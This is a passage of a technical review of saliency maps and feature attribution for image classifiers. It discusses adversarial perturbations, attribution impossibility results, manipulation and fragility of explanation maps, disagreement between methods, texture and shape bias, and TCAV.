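In *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021), Zhao, Ma and colleagues looked for patterns that people can see. For each class, they selected a small set of pixels from one picture and pasted it onto pictures of other classes. They measured the pattern's predictive power as the share of those pictures that the network then assigned to the class, divided by the network's normal accuracy on that class. With a ResNet-50, patterns covering 5% of the picture averaged 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.70 on 50 ImageNet classes, while patterns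 covering 1% had almost no effect. Low normal accuracy can inflate this ratio. One pattern for "chain" scored 2.65, mostly because the network recognised only 26% of real chains.

Many of these class-wise patterns contain recognisable shapes, such as several acorns or ants. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method finds what a network has learned well, whereas universal perturbations exploit regions of the input space that it has hardly learned. But universal perturbations with a limit of 8 had practically the same predictive power as the 5% patterns, about 0.6 on both datasets, so the distinction rests largely on which patterns make sense to people.

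### Features that people overlook

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such faint patterns can be real evidence about the class. They treat a feature as any function $g$ that turns a picture into a number. With $y = 1$ for cats and $y = -1$ for dogs, a feature is useful but not robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, g(x)\big] > 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, g(x + \delta)\Big] < 0$$

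where $\delta$ ranges over all sufficiently small changes. For example, a fine texture might make certain pixels 2 units brighter in photographs of cats and 2 units darker in photographs of dogs. Nobody would notice, but the texture predicts the class. A change of 10 units is enough to turn a cat's +2 into −8.

Their main experiment tests whether photographs contain such features. For every training picture in CIFAR-10, they picked a new class at random, altered the picture imperceptibly so that a trained network assigned it to that class, and labeled it accordingly. The labels therefore look like nonsense to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a harder version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network relying on the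 visible content would answer wrongly. The new network still got 43.7% right. The alterations must have contained something that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if a classifier relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A saliency map that shows only what people recognise leaves out part of the evidence the model uses, and one that includes everything will look partly like static. This gives some support to the suspicion that the scattered pixels in raw gradient maps matter.

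Some critics question how widely the result applies. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network, but a new network trained on the altered images learns nothing useful, so not all perturbations work through predictive features. Goh found that a little of the new network's accuracy in the original experiment could come from visible features that the alterations had slightly strengthened. This can hardly explain the harder version of the experiment, where visible features were misleading.

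Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a broader objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained networks on pictures that contained only the faint features, using ordinary classification and three methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden patches. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods reached only 31% of the accuracy it achieved when trained on the original pictures, against 79% for pictures with only robust features. They conclude that the faint features are more like shortcuts specific to one way of training. But the features do work in ordinary classification, so an explanation of an ordinary classifier has to account for them.

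Another explanation is that the cause lies in the network rather than the photographs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that a ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from just 512 numbers. Many features therefore share the same numbers, an arrangement called superposition, and interfere with one another. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), a perturbation can change one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones that overlap with it. Its experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18 suggest that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Both accounts can be true, but they have different consequences for explaining a decision. If the perturbation works through unrelated features, it needn't resemble anything that helps the network classify real pictures.

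### What the map shows while the pattern is in control

Ye and colleagues did not compute saliency maps, but the linear model above suggests how such maps would look. Its gradient has the same size at every pixel, with or without the pattern, so an unsigned gradient map doesn't change. In a contribution map against a black baseline, if the model adds a pixel of brightness 120, the pattern raises that pixel's contribution from 120 to 130. Hardly anyone would see such small differences on a heatmap, although together they decide the output. The map's values are correct, but it is a mistake to look for the reason for the output in the brightest patch.

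A different baseline would reveal the pattern. If the baseline is the unaltered photograph, the pattern accounts for the whole change in the score. With the pattern alone as the baseline, adding the photograph barely changes the output, so the photograph's contributions to the iguana score must add up to about zero. But choosing either baseline requires already knowing that the pattern is there.

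In real networks the gradients change with the picture, so the map can move. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a ResNet-18 that detects tumour cells in images of breast tissue. One universal perturbation made the network miss the tumour in 319 of the 376 test images it had classified correctly (84.8%). Gradient maps marked the tumour cells before the perturbation was added, but the marks shifted away from them afterwards. In a separate check, perturbations made for single images hardly changed a pathologist's answers. Out of 20 tumour images, the pathologist identified 17 and 18 in two rounds without the perturbations, and 18 both times with them.

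The tissue was the same in both images, and the perturbation changed the network's answer. Someone who saw only the second map might conclude that the network missed the tumour because it relied on other tissue. In one sense this is true, since the network's sensitivity had moved. Foote and colleagues add that even a convincing map, like the first, is not evidence that a model relies on robust features. They show only a few example maps and do not measure how far the marks moved.

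Perturbations made for single photographs give a similar impression. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), an Inception v3 network misclassified an altered photograph as "missile", and the class activation map highlighted a tower in the picture. A viewer could easily believe that the network had mistaken the tower for a missile. The alteration may have worked by making the tower more missile-like to the network, but the map can't show that the unaltered tower would not have caused the mistake. The maps also give no reliable sign that a photograph has been altered. That study found that they moved to completely different regions, while in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) the map for the wrong class came to resemble the original map for the right one.

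Maps do better when the pattern is visible and compact. When Zhao and colleagues pasted their pattern for "tench", a fish, onto other photographs, the Grad-CAM maps shifted to the parts of the pattern with clear shapes. This is evidence for Grad-CAM, since the pasted pixels had changed the answer. Grad-CAM did badly in the reverse test, in which they cut out the 10% of a picture that it marked most strongly and pasted it onto pictures of other classes. The network seldom assigned those pictures to the first picture's class. They admit that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because Grad-CAM is meant to explain one picture, not to find something that works on all of them.

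### Newer models

Universal perturbations still work on recent vision models. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, found that a single perturbation with a limit of 12 disrupts many versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, as well as vision-language models built on it. The perturbation also affects captions and answers to questions. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports one perturbation that works across several large vision transformers for tissue images. Random noise of the same size had a negligible effect, so the effect depends on the pattern's structure. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (November 2026) showed that SAM3, which outlines objects in videos, is also vulnerable. A perturbation made for one type of prompt, such as a click on the object,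 also worked with another, such as a box around it.

Transformers are not generally safer. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared networks on ImageNet and found that universal perturbations halved the accuracy of a conventionally trained ResNet-50. Of two transformers from 2021 pretrained on unlabelled pictures, DINO lost 38% of its accuracy and MoCo lost 64%. The ResNets most vulnerable to universal perturbations mostly remained the most vulnerable after retraining for new tasks (a rank correlation of 0.88). For perturbations made for single images, the correlation was only 0.12.

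Lost accuracy is weaker evidence than the iguana result, because a model can give wrong answers that still depend on the photograph.

### Back to ordinary photographs

A pattern that can control a network's output doesn't necessarily determine how the network classifies ordinary photographs. If the iguana pattern did, VGG19 would classify them all as iguanas.

The texture from the cat and dog example can be minor in an ordinary photograph and decisive in an altered one. Suppose a network adds 5 points for a cat's ears or subtracts 5 for a dog's, then adds the texture's value, which is 2 for an ordinary cat and $-2$ for an ordinary dog. It classifies the image as a cat if the total is positive. An ordinary cat scores $5 + 2 = 7$. With a dog's texture it would still be classified as a cat ($5 - 2 = 3$), but with a dog's ears it would be classified as a dog ($-5 + 2 = -3$), so the ears decide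 the result. If someone adds 10 units of texture to a photograph of an ordinary dog, the total becomes $-5 - 2 + 10 = 3$. The network then classifies the dog as a cat because of the added texture, which is five times as strong as an ordinary cat's.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* argues that natural pictures activate few features at once, which keeps the interference small, while an attacker's perturbation can activate combinations of features that never occur in natural data.

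Features too faint to see can decide how a network classifies ordinary photographs. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on seemingly mislabelled pictures had little else to learn from, yet they classified most unaltered test photographs correctly. It is harder to say how much a normally trained network relies on faint features, since it can also use visible ones.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) repeated that experiment with universal perturbations in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using ResNet-18 networks and ten broad ImageNet classes. Networks trained on perturbations made for single images classified 74.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.2% for networks trained on universal ones and 10% for guessing. Yet only the universal perturbations looked meaningful. When magnified, they contained shapes like dog heads and birds, and the patches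 that most resembled the class had the strongest effect on the network. So the patterns people could recognise carried much less of the information that helps a network classify real photographs.

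## Does a map pin down how the model behaves?

People often use a saliency map to predict what a model would do with a slightly different picture. If the map highlights a watermark, they expect the model's score to fall as the watermark fades. If the map gives a region a value of zero, they expect changes there to make no difference. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some of the most widely used methods justify neither expectation. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the survival results. That inference can fail even when the Shapley values are computed exactly.

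### One attribution, several behaviours

Suppose a model's score $f(t)$ depends only on the brightness $t$ of one patch, where 0 is black and 1 is a medium grey, so the patch could still get brighter. The picture has $t = 1$ and the baseline has $t = 0$. The completeness axiom requires attributions to add up to the change in score from the baseline. Since there is only one feature, every method that satisfies the axiom returns $f(1) - f(0)$.

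| Model | Score | Attribution | Gradient at $t = 1$ | Score if $t$ rises from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $t$ | 1 | 1 | from 1 to 1.1 |
| B | $4t$ up to 0.5, then $3 - 2t$ | 1 | −2 | from 1 to 0.8 |
| C | $3 - 5t$ up to 0.5, then $t$ | −2 | 1 | from 1 to 1.1 |
| D | $1 - 2t$ up to 0.5, then $2t - 1$ | 0 | 2 | from 1 to 1.2 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, yet brightening the patch raises A's score and lowers B's. Model C behaves exactly like A whenever the brightness is 0.5 or higher, but its attribution is −2. Model D has an attribution of zero even though it is twice as sensitive as A.

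All four attributions correctly give the difference between the picture's score and the score with a black patch, but they don't show how the score changes when the picture changes slightly. Blackening the patch has the same weakness, since it lowers the scores of A and B by 1 each. The gradient gives the correct direction of the score's change near the picture in every row.

### The theorem and its proof

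Bilodeau and colleagues treat the problem as a test between two hypotheses. A user wants to know, for example, whether the score rises or falls when one feature increases by a small amount, and has only the attribution to go on. The user's specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models whose score rises. Sensitivity is the same thing for models whose score falls. For any method that is complete and linear, and any way of turning attributions into answers, the theorem states that

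$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves this, with ½ for each. Models A and B show why nobody can do better. Both have an attribution of 1, so someone who sees only that number has to treat them alike. If they answer "falls" 70% of the time, they are right about B 70% of the time and about A 30% of the time.

Linearity here means that when the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. This makes it possible to prove the result for an image one pixel at a time. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both axioms.

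The theorem assumes that the pixel has room to change in both directions and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. A black baseline meets the second condition unless the pixel is nearly black. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that show the behaviours in question near the picture and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition because their outputs are piecewise linear.

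The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the picture and changes the model elsewhere. If we keep model B's rule of $3 - 2t$ from 0.5 upwards and use a straight line with slope $2 + 2\varphi$ between 0 and 0.5, the attribution is $\varphi$, which can be any number. A slope of 4 gives B's attribution of 1, a slope of 2 gives 0, and a slope of −2 gives −2. Any behaviour near the picture can therefore occur with any attribution. If the baseline is an average over many training pictures, the same adjustment works as long as some of them lie outside the range where the behaviour is fixed.

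### Beyond the worst case

This is a worst-case result, because specificity and sensitivity depend on the model that misleads the user most, and training might never produce model B. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the data or the training might give real networks more structure, so they add a result about averages and a set of experiments.

The result about averages concerns models of the form $f(x) = a x^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models. But the proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, and the rate of disagreement depends heavily on that assumption. For $n = 2$ and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the signs disagree for about 31% of the models. With a single baseline of 0.8, they disagree for only about 2%. The result shows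 that failures needn't be rare, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur in real networks.

The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They took 20 test examples per network and, for images, sampled 10 pixels. They varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether brightening it raised the output and whether the output varied unusually much. Then they checked how well the attributions predicted both results.

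On images, all five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients) were close to guessing. On tabular data, such as credit applications, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were again close to guessing in almost every case, but the other three sometimes did much better.

The image result doesn't fit the theorem neatly. The theorem doesn't cover gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a gradient is reliable for small enough changes. If gradients failed too, completeness can't be the whole explanation. One pixel probably has so little effect on an image classifier that its influence is hard to predict by any method. When the researchers tried changes much smaller than 1%, rounding in the computer sometimes left the output exactly the same. The experiment is a good reason to doubt conclusions about single pixels, but people read heatmaps by region, and it is weak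 evidence about a bright patch.

### Same probabilities, different gradients

Gradient maps have a gap of their own. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that anyone can add the same function $g(x)$ to every class score without changing a single probability:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp S_c}{e^{g}\sum_k \exp S_k} = P_c$$

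The gradient of each score, however, changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. In the boat example, subtract $10\cdot\text{mast}$ from both scores:

$$\text{boat} = 3\cdot\text{water} + 2\cdot\text{hull}, \qquad \text{lake} = 3\cdot\text{water} - 10\cdot\text{mast} + 0.8$$

The boat score still leads by 0.7, and the probabilities are unchanged for every possible picture. But the mast, which was the brightest region on the gradient map for "boat", now has a value of zero on that map.

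A map of the lead over "lake" avoids this problem because $g$ cancels. It gives 0 for the water, 2 for the hull and 10 for the mast in both versions. This is a good reason to explain the difference between two scores, or the probability, when the question is why the model chose one class over another. Srinivas and Fleuret add that deletion tests should track probabilities or accuracy for the same reason.

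Even models with nearly identical probabilities can have very different gradients. Adding a very fine ripple, $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$, to the logarithm of a probability changes it by at most $\varepsilon$ but changes its gradient by up to $m\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the gradient can change by 10 while the output barely changes.

In practice, gradient maps often highlight the object, even though gradients can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a classifier's scores also act as a rough model of what each class looks like. If $\exp S_c(x)$ is roughly proportional to how common picture $x$ is among pictures of class $c$, the gradient shows which changes would make the picture more typical of that class.

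One experiment compared versions of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version's scores fitted the distribution of real pictures better than usual, and another's fitted it worse. The version with the better fit was about six percentage points less accurate, but its gradient maps were clearer and better at finding pixels the network could do without. The version with the worse fit had the noisiest maps.

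One comparison used a network's maps to choose which pixels to remove from another network's input images. The better-fitting network's maps were more accurate than the ordinary network's own maps at identifying pixels the ordinary network could do without. So a map can do well on a removal test because it shows what the class looks like, rather than because it describes the network being tested. Srinivas and Fleuret couldn't explain why ordinary training would produce such a fit, so their account of real maps remains a hypothesis.

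A developer could also exploit this freedom deliberately. Srinivas and Fleuret report that Heo, Joo and Moon showed experimentally in 2019 that one can alter a model to produce arbitrary maps without hurting its performance. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a geometric reason. Real photographs occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel grids. The model's scores on that surface determine how the model responds to changes along the surface, but a designer can freely choose how the model responds to changes that lead off the surface.

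Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of a cat's left and right ears, and the two are equal in every real photograph. A model with score $x_1$ and a model with score $5x_1 - 4x_2$ then agree on all real photographs, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(5, -4)$. An auditor who compares the scores only on real photographs can't tell the models apart. Blackening the right ear of a white cat reveals the difference, because the first score stays at 1 and the second rises from 1 to 5.

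### Same answer, different map

An imperceptible change to the picture can also change the map, even when the model stays fixed. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They compared gradient maps, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, using the absolute values of their scores.

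Even making each pixel 8 brightness steps lighter or darker at random changed which pixels scored highest. For all three methods, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. The overall shape of the map hardly changed, though, so a viewer might not have noticed. Deliberate changes altered the maps much more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the emphasis to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

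Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. They looked for a faint change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\big\| h(x + \delta) - h_{\text{target}} \big\|^2 + \gamma\, \big\| F(x + \delta) - F(x) \big\|^2$$

where $h$ is the map and $F$ is the network's full set of outputs. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs where they were. In one example, the map spelled out a sentence announcing that someone had manipulated it. In another, the map for a dog became the map for a cat.

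The attack worked on VGG-16 for all six methods tested, including Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, with 100 photographs for each. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth. Results were similar on three other networks.

Methods that don't use gradients can also produce unstable maps. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), adding a little random noise to an image of a handwritten digit barely changed a network's confidence in its classification but considerably changed the LIME and occlusion maps.

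Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient maps of the original and the altered picture can both be correct. If the maps differ, the network's responses differ too, so the fragility is in the network. This seems right, but it won't help a doctor decide where to take a biopsy. The maps for two scans that nobody can tell apart, with the same diagnosis, would highlight different places.

### Sharp bends

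A correct map can flip when the image barely changes. Suppose the score is the brightness of the brighter ear, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. If the left ear has brightness 1 and the right ear 0.99, the gradient is 1 for the left ear and 0 for the right. Swapping the two brightnesses swaps the gradients, though the score is still 1 and no one could see the difference between the images. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline flips in the same way. Shapley values hardly change, moving from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505.

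The general explanation is curvature. All pictures with the same score form a surface, like the contour lines on a hiking map, and the gradient points at right angles to it. Where the surface is nearly flat, a small step along it hardly turns the gradient. Where it bends sharply, the same step can turn the gradient a long way. In the example with the ears, the contour has a right-angled corner where both are equally bright. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a smooth network

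$$\| n(p) - n(q) \| \le |\lambda_{\max}| \; d(p, q)$$

where $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the area, and $d$ is the distance between pictures $p$ and $q$ along the surface. Networks built from ReLUs have a kink wherever a unit switches on or off, so the curvature there has no limit. Ghorbani and colleagues add that the number of pixels matters too, because thousands of tiny changes can push the gradient in the same direction.

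This suggests a defence, which is to round off the kinks. When computing the map, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta u}\big)$$

A smaller $\beta$ makes the bend gentler. Since $\max(x_1, x_2)$ equals $x_2$ plus the ReLU of $x_1 - x_2$, the smoothed gradient for the left ear is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(x_1 - x_2)})$. With $\beta = 1$, this gradient is 0.5025 for the first picture and 0.4975 for the second, so the flip practically disappears, but it returns with $\beta = 1000$.

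In their experiments, smoothing recovered the original map from manipulated pictures and made new attacks harder, even when the attacker knew about it. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as much computation. However, a smoothed map describes a smoothed network. A map that gives each ear half the weight may be what the user wants, but it doesn't show how the real network responds to a tiny change. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest training the network itself so that its output curves less, which would make an unsmoothed map steadier too.

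### How stable should a map be?

Most robustness tests compare maps for pictures that look alike to people. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the network may respond to such pictures differently. In one example, faint random noise made a network misclassify about half of the copies of an image, and slightly stronger noise made it misclassify 85%. If the output changes, the map probably should too, and a test that marks the map down for changing is measuring the network's weakness.

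They propose to count two pictures as similar only if the pixels and the score for the predicted class are both close:

$$\| x - \tilde x \|_2 \le \rho \quad \text{and} \quad \big| S_c(x) - S_c(\tilde x) \big| \le \delta$$

For each image, they train a second network, called a generator, to produce many such neighbours, and then average the distance between the maps. A smaller average means the method is more robust.

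The objection works well against tests that simply add noise. It is weaker against deliberate manipulation, because Dombrowski and colleagues had already kept the outputs almost constant, so their altered pictures would count as similar under the new definition too. Kiourti and colleagues also chose a large $\delta$ in practice, so their neighbours were limited mostly by the requirement that the class stay the same. Pictures can also get equal scores for different reasons. The two pictures of the cat have exactly the same score, but one gets it from the left ear and the other from the right, so perhaps the map *ought* to change.

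Complete stability also has a drawback. Methods whose attributions never jump can fail to show how to change an input near the boundary between two classes, because the right change switches abruptly there. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2022 proof of this by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven.

### When methods disagree

Different maps of the same decision may disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one explanation method and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Almost none of them compared the scores, because different methods measure different things.

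The researchers then measured how much the methods disagreed when applied to a ResNet-18 on 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly.

Both numbers can be misleading. The regions came from hand-made outlines of the objects in each photograph, so LIME and KernelSHAP usually had only a few regions to rank. A correlation over all pixels also counts the order of thousands of pixels that hardly matter, so two maps could both highlight the dog and still have a correlation near zero.

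Methods can also disagree without contradicting each other, because they can measure different things. On a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features each, plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. We'd expect this if the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, as with the mast and the water in the boat example.

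People seldom resolve such conflicts by measuring how well each explanation fits the model. In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations from this dataset and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it, and gradient times input in 7% of its pairs. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and only two suggested measuring the fit to the model.

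*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them, and letting the developer choose how much agreement to require. This would spare users some confusion and might favour simpler models. But agreement is poor evidence about how a model behaves. Every complete method gives an attribution of 1 for both model A and model B, so none reveals that the two respond in opposite ways.

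### Asking the model directly

In some cases the theorem does not cover, attributions do show how a model behaves. In a linear model, the response to a feature is the same everywhere, so all the common methods recover it. If we know that the score never changes direction as a feature increases, a positive attribution for a pixel brighter than the baseline means that brightening the pixel raises the score. This fails for Model B only because its score changes direction at 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues note that just limiting how steep the model can be is not enough. For small enough changes, the plain gradient correctly gives the response of any model that has a gradient.

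For larger changes, they recommend running the model on altered pictures. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$ of a feature's present value, and the model's output can't change faster than a rate $L$. A change of that size can't be confined to a single brightness value, so random tries will eventually hit it. With $n$ tries, the user never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of

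$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five tries are enough to reach 92%. With ten pixels that can vary independently, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 tries to get above 90%. Each extra pixel multiplies that number by about 2.5, so 20 pixels would take about 200 million. For a real network, $L$ is also hard to know.

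A narrower question requires fewer runs of the model. Someone who suspects that the model relies on a watermark can fade the whole watermark in and out as a single feature, rather than vary its pixels separately, and watch the output over a handful of runs. Methods such as RISE also query the model with altered pictures, and they need far fewer queries than a search over all combinations, but Bilodeau and colleagues found no proof of which questions these methods can be used to answer reliably.

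## Does knowing where the model looked tell us what it computed?

A saliency map shows only where a model looked, and Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this does not explain the model's decision. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph with two maps, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Rudin argues that a map can show which parts of an image the classifier ignores, but not what it does with the rest. Papers that print only the map for the correct label hide this problem, because readers can't see that the map for an absurd label would look much the same.

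This example is a single photograph, and two maps can look alike for a harmless reason. If the dog's face raises the husky score and lowers the flute score by the same amount, maps that don't show whether a feature raises or lowers a score will be identical. Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, give nearly the same map for every class, but others don't. The flute example therefore supports a fair criticism of certain methods and certain ways of drawing the results.

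The deeper part of the objection applies even to a perfect map. Take two neighbouring stripes of a zebra, a white one with brightness $a = 1$ and a black one with brightness $b = 0$, and two models:

$$\text{total} = a + b, \qquad \text{contrast} = |a - b|$$

The first model responds to a light-coloured animal and the second to stripes, but both give this image a score of 1. An unsigned gradient map gives each stripe a 1 in both models. Against a black baseline, the white stripe accounts for the whole score in both models, and blackening it takes both scores to 0. Only the signs of the gradient differ. Painting the black stripe white raises the first score to 2 and lowers the second to 0.

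### Fur or outline?

A bright patch on a cat in a saliency map could mean that the network recognised the cat's outline or its fur, since both are in the same place. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the texture of another. One of their pictures has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified it as an Indian elephant.

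They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 kinds of object and showed them to people and to four convolutional networks. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The network's preference for texture over shape came more from the training data than from the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture 81% of the time. A saliency map that highlighted the whole cat would be consistent with a network that relied on either texture or shape.

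Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find three faults in the experiment that people for years summed up by saying that convolutional networks see texture and humans see shape. The "texture" of a picture often contained colours and pieces of outline. It also covered the background, not just the object, so the networks got more texture than shape. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

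Burgert and colleagues avoid the conflict altogether. They weaken one kind of feature at a time and measure how much accuracy survives. To break up an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the pieces; a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges weakens the texture. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 photographs, and these are the shares of their original accuracy that remained:

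| | Overall shape broken up | Parts broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older network relied mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this reliance. The comparison between people and networks is convincing, but the comparison between columns is weaker because the changes differ in strength. By the paper's measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates straight edges that the original photographs don't contain, as they acknowledge.

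The dispute is partly about what counts as texture and what counts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a contour. Burgert and colleagues would call those contours local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that recognises small pieces and relies rather little on their arrangement.

The features that networks relied on in the same tests also varied by field. Networks for medical images depended more on colour than networks for ordinary photographs did, and networks for aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture. Someone used to reading the bright patches on a saliency map as object parts would probably misread the map of a skin scan.

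### Testing a concept by name

Researchers have tried to add the missing "what" in several ways. The first is to ask about one idea at a time. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know, for instance, whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score. Their method, called TCAV, works like this:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
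2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction $v$ in which it separates them is the concept activation vector for "striped".
4. For each zebra photograph, measure whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score.

If $h$ is the class score as a function of the layer's activations, the last step is a derivative:

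$$S(x) = \nabla h(\text{activations of } x) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive. A random set of pictures also yields a direction, just as a random network can yield a plausible map. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures each time, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from one half.

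The test showed that GoogLeNet and Inception v3 associated stripes with zebras and red with fire engines. They also associated the concept "female" with aprons, although nobody had trained them to recognise gender. A saliency map could have highlighted the person in the apron, but it couldn't have shown the link to gender.

Kim and colleagues trained four networks to check TCAV against an approximately known answer. The training pictures showed zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a word written at the bottom. The word was always correct for one network and less reliable for the others. They then tested the networks on pictures without words, where a network would stay accurate if it had been using the picture. For cabs, the networks used mainly the picture, and for cucumbers some used the word. The TCAV scores followed this pattern closely, but people who saw saliency maps of two of the networks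 could hardly tell whether the picture or the word had mattered more.

Another network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The score for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 was also high for grade 1, and the network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor who saw this wanted the network to give aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

TCAV has some of the weaknesses of gradient maps. The derivative is zero wherever the response has levelled off, as with the two white ears. TCAV also counts only the derivative's sign, so a concept that raises the score very slightly in every photograph gets a perfect 1. And it can test only concepts that someone thinks to look for. If the network relies on a hospital's tag and nobody collects pictures of tags, TCAV won't detect this.

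### Splitting one map into many

Concept relevance propagation needs no list of concepts in advance. It starts from layer-wise relevance propagation, which hands the class score back through the network in shares. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, add a filter to the rule:

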